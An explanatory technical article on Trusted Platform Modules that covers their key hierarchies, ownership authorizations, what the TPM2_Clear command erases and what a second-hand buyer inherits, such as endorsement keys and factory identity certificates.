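# Clearing a Trusted Platform Module: what is erased, what the next owner inherits, and what this means for AI accelerators

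## What is a TPM, and what does it mean to own one?

A trusted platform module (TPM) is a small security component inside a computer. It holds cryptographic keys, keeps a record of the software the computer started, and signs statements about that record for other machines to check. The Trusted Computing Group, a not-for-profit industry body, publishes the standard TPMs follow. Some TPMs are separate chips with their own processor and memory, while others are firmware that runs on the computer's main processor in a protected mode. In both cases, the rest of the computer can reach the TPM's contents only through a fixed set of commands.

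When a computer changes hands, its TPM goes with it. If a hosting company sells a used server to a bank, the bank receives a TPM that contains a factory identity unique to that TPM, along with the hosting company's keys, stored data and passwords. The bank will want to keep the factory identity, which helps show that the TPM is genuine, and remove what the hosting company left. The TPM standard provides a command for this, TPM2_Clear, whose effect depends on how a TPM sorts its keys into families and who controls each family. Buyers and lessees of AI accelerators, the processors that train and run AI models, face a similar question about what they receive, since those chips also carry factory identities.

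### What a TPM does

In cryptography, a key pair consists of a private key, which its holder keeps secret, and a public key, which anyone may have. The holder uses the private key to sign and decrypt messages, and others use the public key to check those signatures and to encrypt messages to the holder. A certificate is a signed statement by some authority that a particular public key belongs to a particular person or device. A nonce is a fresh random number that one party sends and the other includes in its signed reply, so that nobody can pass off an old reply as a new one.

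When the server boots, the first code to run on its processor computes a hash (a short digest) of the firmware that comes next and sends the digest to the TPM. That firmware can do the same for the following program, and so on up to the operating system. The TPM keeps the results in platform configuration registers. Software cannot simply write a value of its choice into one of these registers. It can only extend the register, which means

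new value = H(old value ‖ digest)

where H is a hash function and ‖ joins two strings of data end to end. One register can therefore absorb any number of measurements, and its final value depends on all of them and on their order. A separate log lists the individual measurements, and anyone can check the log by recomputing the hashes.

To learn what the server is running, a remote party (the verifier) sends a nonce, and the TPM returns a signed statement that covers the nonce and the chosen registers. A signed statement by a device about its identity or software is called an attestation. The TPM signs it with an attestation key (AK), which signs only hashes that the TPM has computed itself. The TPM can also hash and sign outside data with this key, but not if the data begins with the four-byte marker that starts every message the TPM generates about its own state. Without that check, malware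 on the server could write a false report and have the TPM sign it.

None of this stops bad software from running. The Trusted Computing Group's *Trusted Platform Module Library Part 1* (2019), the architecture volume of the standard, allows a computer to enter any state, including an insecure one, as long as it reports that state accurately. "Trust" in this literature means only an expectation of behaviour, and the same volume gives the example of people expecting a thief to behave like a thief. The verifier still has to decide whether the reported software is acceptable.

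### Four families of keys

A TPM has little memory, so it stores most keys outside itself, usually as encrypted files on the computer's disk, and loads them when a program needs them. Encryption protects those files from disclosure but not from deletion. The TPM also holds a few root secrets, which the Trusted Computing Group calls primary seeds. These are large random values that the TPM never exports in any form. A seed must have at least twice as many bits as the security strength of the strongest algorithm on the TPM, so a TPM that offers the AES-256 cipher needs seeds of at least 512 bits.

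Each seed is the root secret of a hierarchy, a family of keys with its own authority. Three hierarchies persist when the power goes off, and a fourth is temporary.

| Hierarchy | Who controls it | Seed | When the seed normally changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Platform | The platform firmware, on behalf of the computer's manufacturer | Platform primary seed | Never in ordinary use; only the platform authority can replace it |
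| Storage | The owner | Storage primary seed | When someone clears the TPM, as at a change of owner |
| Endorsement | The privacy administrator | Endorsement primary seed | Never in ordinary use; only the platform authority can replace it |
| Null | Nobody; its password is always empty | Null seed | At every TPM reset, such as a normal restart from power-off |

The platform hierarchy is controlled by the manufacturer's boot firmware, commonly known as BIOS or UEFI. This firmware often has to verify signatures, for instance on its own updates. A faulty update can be dangerous because on some machines the firmware manages heat, and managing it badly could start a fire. Having its own hierarchy lets the firmware use the TPM's cryptographic functions, so the manufacturer doesn't have to pay for a second set.

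It also gives the firmware the strongest authority in the chip. The platform authority can replace all three persistent seeds, reset the other parties' passwords and switch off their hierarchies. Its own password becomes empty at every reset, and the Trusted Computing Group expects the firmware to set a new, unguessable one. If the firmware skipped this step, any software that ran afterwards could use the platform authority. After the bank buys the server, the manufacturer's firmware still controls the platform hierarchy, as it did under the previous owner, so the bank does not have sole control of the TPM.

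The storage hierarchy is for the operating system and applications. A disk-encryption program, for example, can protect its key with a storage root key, the key at the top of this hierarchy, so that the disk unlocks only in that machine. Most of what the hosting company created in the TPM while it had the server would belong to this hierarchy.

The endorsement hierarchy holds the TPM's identity. Its main key, the endorsement key (EK), permanently identifies one TPM. The manufacturer normally supplies an EK certificate, a signed statement that the key belongs to a genuine TPM. The EK is also a privacy risk, because anyone who sees the same key in several places can link the records and follow one machine, and perhaps one person, across them.

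For this reason the standard separates the privacy administrator, who controls the use of the identity, from the owner, who controls storage. In many organisations the same people hold both roles, but a cautious home user can switch off the endorsement hierarchy and still use the TPM for disk encryption. The privacy administrator can control when software may use the identity but cannot replace the endorsement seed, which matters in a resale.

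The null hierarchy is for temporary keys. Programs can create keys in it much as they do in the other hierarchies, but its seed changes at each reset, which makes any file containing an encrypted null-hierarchy key useless. Any such keys created before the bank received the server will be unusable once the bank switches it on.

### How a seed and a template make a key

The keys at the top of a hierarchy are called primary keys. A TPM does not have to store them, because it can recompute them from the hierarchy's seed and a template, which is the public description of the key that the user wants. The template states the key's type (such as RSA or elliptic-curve), its size or curve, what the key may do, and any policy that restricts its use. It also has a field named "unique", which the caller can set to any value of the right form.

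The TPM hashes the template and feeds the hash, the seed and a short label for the purpose into a deterministic random bit generator, an algorithm that turns the same starting values into the same stream of random-looking bits every time. The key-generation routine then draws on that stream wherever it would otherwise draw on true randomness:

primary key = KeyGen(DRBG(seed, H(template), label))

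For an RSA key, the routine uses the bits to search for two large primes. Given the same bits, it tries the same candidates and finds the same primes, so the same seed and template always produce the same key. Changing the value in the template's "unique" field produces an unrelated key, and so does using the same template on another TPM, because its seed is different.

The designers chose a seed to save memory. TPM 1.2, the previous generation, supported only RSA with a few common settings, while version 2.0 allows many algorithms. According to the Trusted Computing Group, storing a ready-made endorsement key for each likely choice would have taken a prohibitive amount of memory. With a seed, the manufacturer can generate keys from several templates at the factory, certify the public halves and ship the TPM with no endorsement key stored in it. When the bank's administrator later enters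 one of the same templates, the TPM recomputes the key, whose public half matches the one in the certificate.

Manufacturers may choose the endorsement seed outside the TPM and inject it, computing the matching keys on faster equipment. Finding RSA primes takes longer for some seeds than for others, and the Trusted Computing Group suggests that manufacturers can help customers by discarding the slow seeds. A buyer who relies on the certificate of such a TPM must also trust that the factory kept no copy of the seed.

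All other keys are ordinary keys. The TPM generates each one once, using its random number generator, and returns the private part in encrypted form for the user to store. If the user loses this encrypted copy, the TPM cannot recreate the key from a template. TPM2_CreatePrimary, the command that creates primary keys, never returns the private part, so the user has no such copy to lose. The Trusted Computing Group's *Trusted Platform Module 2.0 Library Part 3* (2025) keeps this rule and lets users either store a primary key persistently in the TPM or recreate it when they need it.

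A change in the TPM's firmware is the one exception to the rule that a template always gives the same key. Revisions of the standard before 1.38 used a different derivation function from later ones, so updating a TPM from an earlier revision to 1.38 or later can make an old template yield a new key. The Trusted Computing Group requires a TPM updated in this way to keep producing the endorsement keys that the manufacturer certified, but not other primary keys. An owner's storage root key could therefore change in an update even though the certified endorsement keys stay the same. Sometimes users want a key to depend on the firmware version. SecurityInfoWatch's *New TPM specification redefines firmware security for connected devices* describes a later addition, "firmware-limited objects", which binds keys such as the endorsement key to a particular TPM firmware version, so that an administrator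 can get cryptographic evidence that a patch is in place.

### Ownership as control of passwords and policies

The Trusted Computing Group gives ownership a narrow definition. To take ownership of a TPM is to set three authorizations:

- the owner authorization, which governs the storage hierarchy and lets its holder reserve parts of the TPM's permanent memory;
- the endorsement authorization, which the privacy administrator uses to create primary keys in the endorsement hierarchy and to control whether that hierarchy is available;
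- the lockout authorization, which resets the TPM's defence against password guessing, and can also authorize the clear command.

The guessing defence exists mainly for stolen computers. If a thief tries one password after another to get the data on a disk, the TPM stops accepting attempts after too many failures. The TPM cannot distinguish a thief from a forgetful employee, so the lockout authorization lets the rightful holder lift the block.

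An authorization can be a secret value that works as a password, or a policy, which is a digest of conditions that a user must satisfy, such as particular values in the platform configuration registers. No one can satisfy a policy that hasn't been set, but an unset password is empty and still valid. On a TPM with no owner, any software with access to the TPM's commands can therefore use the owner's powers or set the password first. An administrator who wants to rely on policy alone sets the password to a long random number and discards the number.

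In practice the new "owner" is often a program. The Trusted Computing Group expects the operating system to set the passwords after a clear and manage them on the owner's behalf. A company may therefore own thousands of TPMs in the standard's sense even though no employee has seen any of the passwords.

The definition of TPM ownership does not depend on legal title. If the hosting company ships the server without clearing the TPM, the bank has title to the machine, but the hosting company's passwords remain in force. The bank's administrators cannot use the owner's powers until they learn those passwords or clear the TPM. Under a lease, a customer sets the authorizations on hardware that belongs to someone else. A sales contract can oblige the seller to clear the TPM or hand over the passwords, but the TPM checks only the password or the policy.

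These authorizations do not give the owner, the privacy administrator or the platform firmware access to users' keys and data. If a key has its own password, the owner cannot use it without that password, but can destroy it along with everything else in the storage hierarchy. The bank could therefore take full control of the TPM and still be unable to use any key that the hosting company's staff had protected with a password.

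### TPM 1.2 and the current standard

Older machines may contain a TPM 1.2, which is defined in the Trusted Computing Group's *TPM 1.2 Main Specification* (last revision 116). It has a single hierarchy under a single owner authorization, with one storage root key at the top. The TPM generates that key at random rather than deriving it from a seed, so nobody can recreate the key once it is gone. One administrator ultimately controls both the storage keys and the identity functions. Turning off the hierarchy turns off the TPM, so firmware developers could not rely on a TPM being available. TPM 2.0 gave the firmware and the privacy administrator their own domains, and it made the TPM useful to applications without special set-up.

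The current version of the library specification is 185, from March 2026; the Trusted Computing Group's *TPM 2.0 Library* page lists nothing newer. The group's *New computing specification implements PQC measures to protect users from quantum attacks* (2026) describes two additions that should withstand attack by quantum computers. Endorsement keys can now use ML-KEM, an algorithm for exchanging secrets, and attestation keys can use ML-DSA, a signature algorithm. The group still maintains the 2019 text, and its *Errata for TCG Trusted Platform Module Library* (2026) is dated 11 August. This maintenance matters to second-hand buyers because a server resold today almost certainly contains a TPM built to an earlier version.

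## What does clearing a TPM erase?

TPM2_Clear deletes the owner's keys, data and passwords from the TPM's memory. The owner's encrypted key files remain on disk but become useless because the command replaces the storage seed. The manufacturer's identity and the platform firmware's data stay in the TPM.

### Who can run the command

The command requires either the lockout authorization or the platform authorization. The owner's password is not enough. Before the sale, the hosting company would normally run the command from the server's operating system, using the lockout authorization.

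Until someone sets a lockout password, any program that can send commands to the TPM can clear it. In the mailing-list thread *Relating tpm2_createprimary, Primary Seeds, and tpm2_clear*, John S (2020) wrote that the Linux clear tool seemed "exceptionally dangerous", because one careless use destroys the keys an owner has built up. Rowan Moul, another developer in the thread, advised anyone who relies on recomputing primary keys to set a lockout password.

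Someone who forgets the password for lockout authorization can't guess it quickly, because the TPM refuses further attempts for a while after a wrong one. The Trusted Computing Group's *Trusted Platform Module Library Part 3* (2016), a draft for public review, lets the holder of the lockout authorization set the wait in seconds. If the wait is set to zero, the machine has to restart before another attempt.

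An administrator can also block clearing. The command TPM2_ClearControl can switch on a flag, disableClear, and while the flag is on, TPM2_Clear returns an error to every caller. Either the lockout or the platform authorization can switch the flag on, but only the platform authorization can switch it off. If the hosting company had used the flag to guard against accidents, its administrators could no longer clear the server's TPM from the operating system. The Trusted Computing Group's 2025 text also describes a read-only mode, in which the TPM rejects both commands. Only the platform authorization can start or end that mode.

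The firmware holds the platform authorization, so it can clear the TPM for a person at the machine who knows none of the passwords. Moul expected most PCs to offer this in their setup menu. The manufacturer can make the TPM require physical presence, a signal that someone is at the machine, in addition to the platform authorization.

If disableClear is on, the firmware has to switch it off before clearing the TPM. In the PC firmware code in the repository of QEMU, an open-source machine emulator, the clear routine first calls TPM2_ClearControl with the platform authorization and stops if that call fails. A note in *tpm2_clearcontrol(1)*, the manual page for the tpm2-tools Linux command that changes the flag, says that the platform authorization can always clear the TPM. This is slightly misleading, because the standard requires the flag to be off first.

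The bank can use the firmware menu to take over the server's TPM without the hosting company's help. A thief could do the same, but that would destroy the TPM's keys to the stolen disk.

### What the reference code does

The Trusted Computing Group's *Trusted Platform Module Library Part 3* (2014) includes program code for each command, as a model for manufacturers. The code for TPM2_Clear works in this order:

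1. It checks that the TPM can write to its non-volatile memory and that disableClear is off. If either check fails, it returns an error and changes nothing.
2. It takes a new storage seed from the random number generator.
3. It takes new proof values for the storage and endorsement hierarchies. A proof value is a secret with which the TPM later recognises data that it produced itself.
4. It switches both hierarchies on, whatever their previous setting.
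5. It empties the owner, endorsement and lockout passwords and removes the three matching policies.
6. It removes both hierarchies' keys and other objects from working memory and from persistent memory. It also deletes the owner's NV indices, which are named slots in the non-volatile memory.
7. It returns the defence against password guessing to its initial settings.
8. It sets the TPM's clock to zero, along with the counters for restarts and for audited commands.

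The fourth step could surprise a user who had switched off the endorsement hierarchy for privacy. A clear switches that hierarchy back on with an empty password, so the user has to switch it off again.

In the sixth step, the TPM deletes NV indexes defined with the owner authorization and keeps those defined by the firmware. According to the Trusted Computing Group's change history for the TPM standard, FIPS 140 (the US government's standard for cryptographic modules) requires a TPM to erase an index's contents when it deletes the index. Without that requirement, deletion might only mark the memory as free.

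A program that clears the TPM with the lockout password must check the TPM's reply against an empty password. The TPM authenticates its reply with the password that authorized the command, and clearing has already emptied that password by the time the TPM replies.

### How the command has changed since 2014

The code in the 2016 draft follows the same order, then takes two more steps. It resets any passwords on the platform configuration registers without changing the registers' contents, so the record of what the server booted survives until the next restart. It also increases a counter that normally goes up when one of the registers changes.

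The counter can stop a program from using a session that it prepared before the TPM was cleared. To satisfy a policy, a program opens a session with the TPM and shows step by step that the conditions hold. Someone might clear the TPM after the program finishes these steps but before it uses the session. If the policy includes a check on the registers, the session is tied to the counter's current value, and the clear makes that value out of date. The Trusted Computing Group notes that this works even if the check covers no registers. The change history lists the addition under revision 131.

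The 2016 code also appears to contain a mistake. The text of the same draft requires the command to empty the endorsement policy, but the code overwrites only the digests of the owner and lockout policies. However, it sets the hash algorithm of all three policies to null, which probably leaves the old endorsement policy unusable.

The change history records under revision 128 that the clear command changes the endorsement hierarchy's proof value. The 2014 code, at revision 116, already did this, so the entry corrected only the description. The Trusted Computing Group's 2025 text lists the same effects as the 2016 draft. Both lists omit the defence against password guessing, the audit counter and the register passwords, all of which the 2016 code resets. After a clear, an owner can read the settings of the guessing defence from the TPM.

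### Why one new seed disables every key file

The keys in a hierarchy form a tree. As the book chapter *Hierarchies* explains, the top-level keys encrypt the keys below them. For the server's storage hierarchy, the chain looks like this:

storage seed + template → storage root key

file for key A = Encrypt(storage root key, private part of A)

file for key B = Encrypt(key A, private part of B)

(In practice, each parent encrypts with its own symmetric secret, not its public key.) To load key B, the TPM must first load key A, and for that it needs the storage root key. A clear removes any persistent copy of the storage root key. The TPM can still generate a key from the same template, but the new seed produces an unrelated key that cannot decrypt the file for key A, so key A and everything below it are lost.

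John S twice ran the Linux command for creating a primary key on a real TPM and got the same RSA key both times. After a clear, the same command produced a completely different key. He had read that the seeds were permanent and had expected to recover the old key "no matter what data is cleared or erased". William Roberts of Intel replied that the clear command replaces the storage seed but not the other seeds.

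This method is practical for the seller because the TPM needs no record of how many key files exist or where they are. The hosting company may have thousands, including forgotten copies on backup tapes, and one new random number disables them all. Restoring an old disk image does not make the files usable again, because the image contains the files but not the old seed, which never left the TPM and is too long to guess.

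Clearing a TPM disables keys only where they depend on the seed being replaced. The standard has a command for duplicating suitable keys to another TPM, and the copy still works there after the original TPM is cleared. If a program exported a decrypted secret and saved it elsewhere, that copy survives too.

### Why the endorsement hierarchy needs a new proof value

Clearing a TPM does not change the endorsement seed, so the endorsement key (EK) survives. An owner can create ordinary keys with the EK as their parent. If the encryption of those keys depended only on the endorsement seed, the hosting company's old key files would still load on the bank's server after the clear.

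Either company could then misuse an attestation key (AK) that the hosting company had created under the EK. If the hosting company's customers still trusted the AK, software on the bank's server could load it from the old file and sign statements that those customers would attribute to the hosting company. If the hosting company got a program running on the bank's server, it could load the AK and sign reports about the bank's software. A password on the AK would stop the bank but not the hosting company, which knows the password.

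The new proof value for the endorsement hierarchy prevents this. Later versions of the reference code mix the proof values into the secret that the EK uses to encrypt its child keys. After a clear, the EK has the same key pair and certificate, but this secret is different, so the old files no longer load.

A manufacturer may take the proof values from the random number generator, as the reference code does, or calculate them from the seeds. In the second case, the Trusted Computing Group requires the calculation for the endorsement hierarchy to use both seeds. It describes a construction with two HMACs (an HMAC is a hash that depends on a secret key):

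endorsement proof = HMAC(endorsement seed, HMAC(storage seed, …))

A value calculated from the endorsement seed alone would stay the same after a clear, but adding the storage seed to the calculation would make the value change with every clear.

Clearing a TPM removes the objects in both the owner and endorsement hierarchies from its memory, although the only seed lost is the owner hierarchy's. Of the endorsement objects, the new owner can recreate only the primary keys. Roberts wrote in the mailing-list thread that a clear loses only objects in the owner's hierarchy, which leaves out the endorsement objects that can't be recreated.

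### One server, before and after

Suppose the hosting company's server holds five typical items when an administrator clears its TPM. A program has sealed the disk key, which means the TPM will decrypt it only if the server has booted the expected software. In this example, the AK's parent is the storage root key.

| Item | Where it is | Before the clear | After the clear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Storage root key | The TPM's persistent memory | Encrypts the keys directly below it | Gone; the same template now gives a different key |
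| Sealed disk key | An encrypted file on the disk | The TPM decrypts it at boot, and the disk unlocks | The file is still there, but the TPM cannot decrypt it |
| AK | An encrypted file on the disk | Signs attestations for the hosting company | The file is still there, but the TPM cannot load the key |
| Owner NV index | The TPM's non-volatile memory | Holds a small record, such as a configuration value | Gone; the memory is free for the next owner |
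| Saved context of the AK | An encrypted file on the disk | The TPM can reload the AK from it | The TPM rejects the file |

A TPM has room for only a few loaded keys. When it is full, software can have it save a loaded key to an encrypted file, called a saved context, and reload it later. Reloading doesn't require loading the parent key again, so a new seed, which changes the storage root key, would not prevent it. Clearing the TPM also changes the hierarchy's proof value, which the file's protection depends on, so the TPM rejects the file. A normal restart from power-off invalidates saved contexts too, so the new proof value matters here mainly when someone clears a TPM while the machine is running.

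Clearing the TPM does not change anything outside the machine. The certificate for the hosting company's AK still exists, and verifiers can still check signatures that the AK made earlier, but the TPM can no longer make new ones with that key.

### Clearing from Windows and Linux

Microsoft's *Clear method of the Win32_Tpm class* describes a method that Windows programs can call to clear the TPM. Before clearing, the method suspends BitLocker, the disk encryption built into Windows, if the clear could otherwise lock the user out. BitLocker resumes once Windows has set up the TPM again. The method has no similar safeguard for other applications. Microsoft warns that they will lose all the TPM keys they created, and tells users to make sure they have another way to reach any data encrypted with those keys.

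The other way to unlock the disk is usually a recovery key, a separate secret that works without the TPM. If the hosting company clears the TPM from the firmware menu and has no recovery key, the data on an encrypted disk is gone for good. An administrator who only wanted to fix a forgotten TPM password can lose a disk's data this way.

A seller may want this result, because nobody can then read the data on the disk. But the seller has to be sure that the TPM held the only key, since anyone with a recovery key can still decrypt the disk. A disk with BitLocker suspended is a greater risk, because Windows leaves a usable, unprotected key on the disk itself. If the hosting company clears the TPM from Windows and ships the server straight away, the bank may be able to read everything on it.

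The Linux command for clearing a TPM is tpm2_clear. According to Arch Linux's *tpm2_clear(1)*, it uses the lockout authorization unless the user selects the platform authorization. On an ordinary computer the platform option will usually fail, because the firmware does not share its password with the operating system. John S got an authorization error for the same reason when trying to create a key in the platform hierarchy.

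Linux can also have the firmware clear the TPM. Since version 258, systemd, the software that starts and manages services on most Linux systems, has included a service that requests a clear at the next boot, when the firmware prompts the user to confirm. Administrators typically attach the service to a factory reset, which restarts the computer anyway. This method needs no lockout password, but someone has to be there to answer the prompt, which is inconvenient for a company with thousands of servers in a remote building. If a boot setting has turned the service off, it reports success without requesting a clear, so a company that relies on it should check that the TPM was cleared.

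### Taking a whole machine out of service

The Trusted Computing Group's *TCG TPM v2.0 Provisioning Guidance* describes a process for putting TPMs into service and for taking them out again (de-provisioning). It covers their use for device identification, key and credential storage, and attestation. The clear command is only one part of retiring a server, and what it does largely determines what must be done beforehand.

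The hosting company should first decrypt or copy any data it wants to keep, because nothing can recover the old seed after a clear. If an administrator has switched on disableClear, the firmware must switch it off before the company can clear the TPM. The company then has to handle the disks separately. TPM2_Clear never writes to a disk, so unencrypted files remain readable, and anyone with another key can still decrypt the encrypted ones.

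The clear command also does not reinstall or check the computer's main firmware, or reset the settings of a network card or any other device with its own memory. If the hosting company, or an intruder on its network, had altered the server's firmware, the altered version would still be there after the clear and would control the platform hierarchy.

The bank can use the TPM's clock as a rough check on whether the hosting company cleared the TPM. The clock counts powered-on time from zero after each clear, and an owner can move it forward but not back. If a three-year-old server arrives with a clock that shows two hours, someone has almost certainly cleared the TPM recently. A reading of 20,000 hours suggests that nobody has. In either case, the bank can clear the TPM from the firmware menu before it creates any keys of its own, when it has nothing there to lose. The storage seed will then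 date from the bank's ownership.

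## What stays in the TPM for the next owner?

Clearing the server's TPM removes any stored endorsement key (EK), but the bank can still obtain the same EK that the hosting company had, and it will match the manufacturer's certificate. The firmware's keys and some NV indices also survive the clear, and some TPMs have other identity keys from the factory.

### How the endorsement key comes back

According to the tpm2-tools manual page for the Linux clear command, users lose all objects created under the hierarchies they clear. These include the stored copy of an EK, but the TPM can recreate the same key pair by repeating the original calculation, because the clear command does not change the endorsement seed and the manufacturer's template is public.

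A TPM 1.2 had a single EK, always a 2048-bit RSA key. A current TPM may have several EKs certified by its manufacturer, such as an RSA key and one or two elliptic-curve keys, and the next owner can re-create all of them after a clear.

Because the seed is permanent, any weakness in how the factory handled it passes to every later owner. *TPMScan* (2024), a study of 78 TPM versions from six vendors, found that manufacturers frequently generate EKs outside the chip. A buyer can read the TPM's tpmGeneratedEPS attribute, which shows whether the TPM generated its endorsement seed or the manufacturer injected it.

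### Checking the key against its certificate

The Trusted Computing Group's *TCG EK Credential Profile* (2024), a draft for public review, describes how to find an EK certificate and re-create the key that belongs to it. On the bank's server, an administrator or a program would do the following:

1. List the NV indices in the range reserved for EK certificates, 0x01C00000 to 0x01C07FFF.
2. Read a certificate and identify its key type from the index number. The certificate for a 2048-bit RSA key is traditionally at 0x01C00002, and the one for a key on the P-256 elliptic curve is at 0x01C0000A. Newer certificates have even numbers from 0x01C00012 upwards.
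3. Call TPM2_CreatePrimary in the endorsement hierarchy with the standard template for that key type. The caller leaves the field for sensitive data empty and usually sets no password.
4. Compare the public key that the TPM returns with the one in the certificate.

If the manufacturer used its own template, it must store that template in the TPM. For the newer certificates, the template is at the next odd-numbered index after the certificate. Some older TPMs also store a nonce, which the caller pads with zeros and puts in the template's "unique" field before creating the key. A program that ignores a stored template or nonce will get a valid key that doesn't match the certificate.

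The index may also be longer than the certificate. The extra bytes have no defined value, so the program has to use the certificate's encoding to find where the certificate ends.

A match shows only that the certificate and the public key belong together. The bank must also check the manufacturer's signature on the certificate, following the chain of signing authorities up to the manufacturer's root certificate. Some TPMs store the intermediate certificates, but the root certificate must not be stored in the TPM, so the bank has to get it from a source it trusts. But a fake TPM could still copy a genuine certificate and return the public key it contains. To rule this out, the bank can send a secret that only the EK's private half can decrypt, as a privacy CA does before it certifies an attestation key (AK).

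A second-hand PC may have a working EK whose certificate has expired. According to the Trusted Computing Group, an EK certificate for a PC is typically valid for five to ten years. For servers, network equipment and other devices not tied to one person, the group recommends an expiry date at the end of the year 9999.

### Why the certificate survives

An EK certificate contains the manufacturer's signature, so the TPM cannot re-create it from the seed. The certificate survives a clear only if the manufacturer stored it in an NV index that the firmware created. A clear leaves these indices in place, and the attribute TPMA_NV_PLATFORMCREATE marks them.

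The Trusted Computing Group recommends setting the attribute on EK certificates but leaves the details to the specifications for each kind of platform. If the manufacturer did not set it, the bank could still re-create the EK after a clear but would need another copy of the certificate. Some certificates are never stored in the TPM, because its memory is limited and manufacturers may keep them elsewhere.

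A manufacturer can also give the index a deletion policy. According to the change history in the Trusted Computing Group's *Trusted Platform Module Library* (2019), nobody can ever delete the index if the policy is impossible to satisfy.

An EK certificate that seems to be missing may only be hidden. The platform firmware can switch off access to all platform-created indices, including those that hold EK certificates. Each restart restores access, but the firmware can switch it off again before the operating system loads.

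### Which keys can be re-created

The same reasoning applies to every primary key in the endorsement hierarchy, not only the manufacturer's EKs. After a clear, the TPM can re-create any of them if someone has the endorsement authorization and supplies the original inputs. It cannot re-create a key made under a parent key, because the private part of that key came from the random number generator.

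Suppose the hosting company created two signing keys in the server's TPM, one as a primary key in the endorsement hierarchy and the other as a child of the EK. The clear makes the child's key file useless, as described earlier, but the primary key can be created again. If the primary key was an AK, a certificate that a privacy CA issued for it before the clear may again match a working key.

Unlike the EK's other children, a key imported from outside the TPM can be restored after a clear. The standard lets a user encrypt a suitable key to the EK's public half, so that the TPM can import it as a child of the EK. A clear disables the file that the TPM produced after the import, but the original encrypted package still works because the EK's private half stays the same. Anyone who has kept the package and can use the EK can import the key again.

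The following inputs determine whether TPM2_CreatePrimary returns the same key:

| Input | Does it change the key? | What this means after a clear |
|---|---|---|
| Endorsement seed | Yes | The seed is unchanged |
| Template, including any policy | Yes | The caller needs exactly the same template |
| "Unique" field in the template | Yes | The caller must know the value, which may be secret |
| Sensitive data | Yes, since revision 1.38 | The caller must know it; for a certified EK it must be empty |
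| Password for the new key | No | The caller can choose a new one |

The last row could surprise a seller, because a password that the hosting company's staff set on a primary key protects only the copy in the TPM. Clearing the TPM removes that copy, and the bank can then create the same private key again with its own password or with none.

A policy gives more protection because it is part of the template. If the hosting company's policy required a signature from one of its own staff before each use of the key, the bank could re-create the key but not use it. The bank also could not remove the policy, because changing the template would produce a different key.

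The older standard EK templates have a policy that requires the endorsement authorization. The new owner sets that authorization after the clear and so gains control of the EK. Some newer templates also allow a password on the key itself.

If the hosting company put a secret, such as 32 random bytes, in the "unique" field or the sensitive data, the bank could not guess it and so could not re-create the key. The hosting company could still re-create the key if it managed to run a program on the bank's server while the endorsement password was empty. The bank can prevent this by setting the password immediately after the clear.

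The Trusted Computing Group strongly recommends that users who want their own primary key in the endorsement hierarchy choose a different template from the manufacturer's and use the "unique" field. This keeps their key separate from the certified EK but doesn't tie it to one owner. A company that wants its keys to disappear at resale should create them in the storage hierarchy instead.

### Factory identity and attestation keys

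For privacy reasons, the EK in a PC or phone should only decrypt, so the device cannot use it to sign a login or an attestation. Some manufacturers therefore add two signing keys at the factory. The device uses the initial device identity (IDevID) key to prove which device it is, for instance when it connects to a cloud service. The initial attestation key (IAK) is an AK that comes with a certificate from the manufacturer, so the buyer can use it to sign attestations without first going to a privacy CA.

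IDevID comes from IEEE 802.1AR, a device identity standard that is not limited to TPMs. The Trusted Computing Group's *Overview of TCG Technologies for Device Identification and Attestation* (2024) describes this kind of identity as one that a device presents externally and that a TPM or similar component anchors internally. The group's *TPM 2.0 Keys for Device Identity and Attestation* specifies the TPM versions of these keys.

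A factory can use the EK to establish the IDevID key. In servers and other devices where privacy is not a central concern, the EK is allowed to sign, so the factory can use it to sign the request for an IDevID certificate. The certificate issuer can then check the EK against a list of the TPMs that the computer's manufacturer has bought.

A clear affects an IDevID key or an IAK differently depending on how the factory set it up. If the key is a primary key in the endorsement hierarchy, the clear removes any stored copy, but the next owner can re-create it from its template. The key's certificate survives if the factory stored it in a platform-created NV index. If the factory used an owner-created index, the clear deletes the certificate, and the next owner has a key without one.

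STMicroelectronics' *ST33KTPM-IDevID* (2025) describes a TPM that comes with both keys. The TPM generated them itself, and both use the P-384 elliptic curve.

| | IDevID | IAK |
|---|---|---|
| What it may sign | Outside data, such as a login message | Only data that the TPM has generated |
| Where the key is | Persistent memory, 0x81020000 | Persistent memory, 0x81020001 |
| Where the certificate is | NV index 0x01C90200 | NV index 0x01C90100 |
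| When the certificate expires | End of the year 9999 | End of the year 9999 |

Both certificates include the chip's serial number and a hash of its RSA EK certificate, so anyone who sees one of these three certificates can link it to the other two.

On this product, the next owner cannot clear the TPM. STMicroelectronics ships it with the clear command permanently disabled and acknowledges that this departs from the TPM standard. The company wants to stop an attacker from making a device unusable by deleting its identity certificates. Customers who order a custom version can ask for the command to stay available.

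This protects the factory identity but makes the TPM harder to resell. Users can create additional identity and attestation keys as primary keys in the endorsement hierarchy, and the next owner has no standard way to remove keys that an earlier owner left. The bank's precaution of clearing every used TPM on arrival would not remove them.

The passwords also need care. Each chip has its own password for the IDevID key and the IAK, which anyone with the right master value can calculate:

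password = last 16 bytes of SHA-256(serial number ‖ master value)

STMicroelectronics gives the master value for the standard version in its public documentation. The serial number is in the certificates, which anyone with access to the TPM can read without a password. The password on a standard chip therefore hardly restricts anyone who can send commands to the TPM.

A customer with its own version gets a master value that isn't public. If that customer sells its machines without passing on the value or the individual passwords, the buyer gets a factory identity it cannot use. The owner password is a separate obstacle, because STMicroelectronics derives it from a random value that it does not share by default, even with the first customer.

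### What else survives a clear

Apart from these special cases, most of what survives belongs to the platform firmware or to the TPM itself. The Trusted Computing Group does not list changes to the following items among the effects of TPM2_Clear:

| What remains | Why | What the next owner should know |
|---|---|---|
| Platform seed and keys | They belong to the firmware | The manufacturer's firmware keeps its own keys and authority |
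| Platform-created NV indices | The command deletes only the owner's indices | They normally include the EK certificates and may hold other firmware data |
| TPM firmware version | Updating is a separate operation | Known flaws remain until someone installs an update |
| Boot-measurement banks | The platform authority chooses them | An outdated hash algorithm may still be in use |
| Highest value of deleted counters | The TPM must prevent counters from going backwards | A new counter may start at a high number |

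The disableClear flag also keeps its value, which is always "off" after a successful clear because the command fails while the flag is on. A new owner who wants the protection has to switch it on again.

The **firmware version** stays the same when a TPM is cleared, so a buyer should check it as well as clearing the TPM. Dell has customers update the firmware with a separate utility, then confirm the new version with the Windows command Get-Tpm. An update can affect what the buyer inherits, because the Trusted Computing Group now says that updates "should" preserve seeds and other state, where it previously said "shall".

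Some newer TPMs also offer firmware-limited EKs, which change with every firmware update. In one design, a small program called a bootloader measures the TPM's firmware before starting it. The bootloader derives the EK from this measurement and its own secret, then signs a certificate identifying the firmware the key belongs to. An attacker who reinstalls old, flawed firmware cannot obtain the new key. Clearing the TPM doesn't alter the firmware, so the next owner should be able to re-create a firmware-limited EK until the next update.

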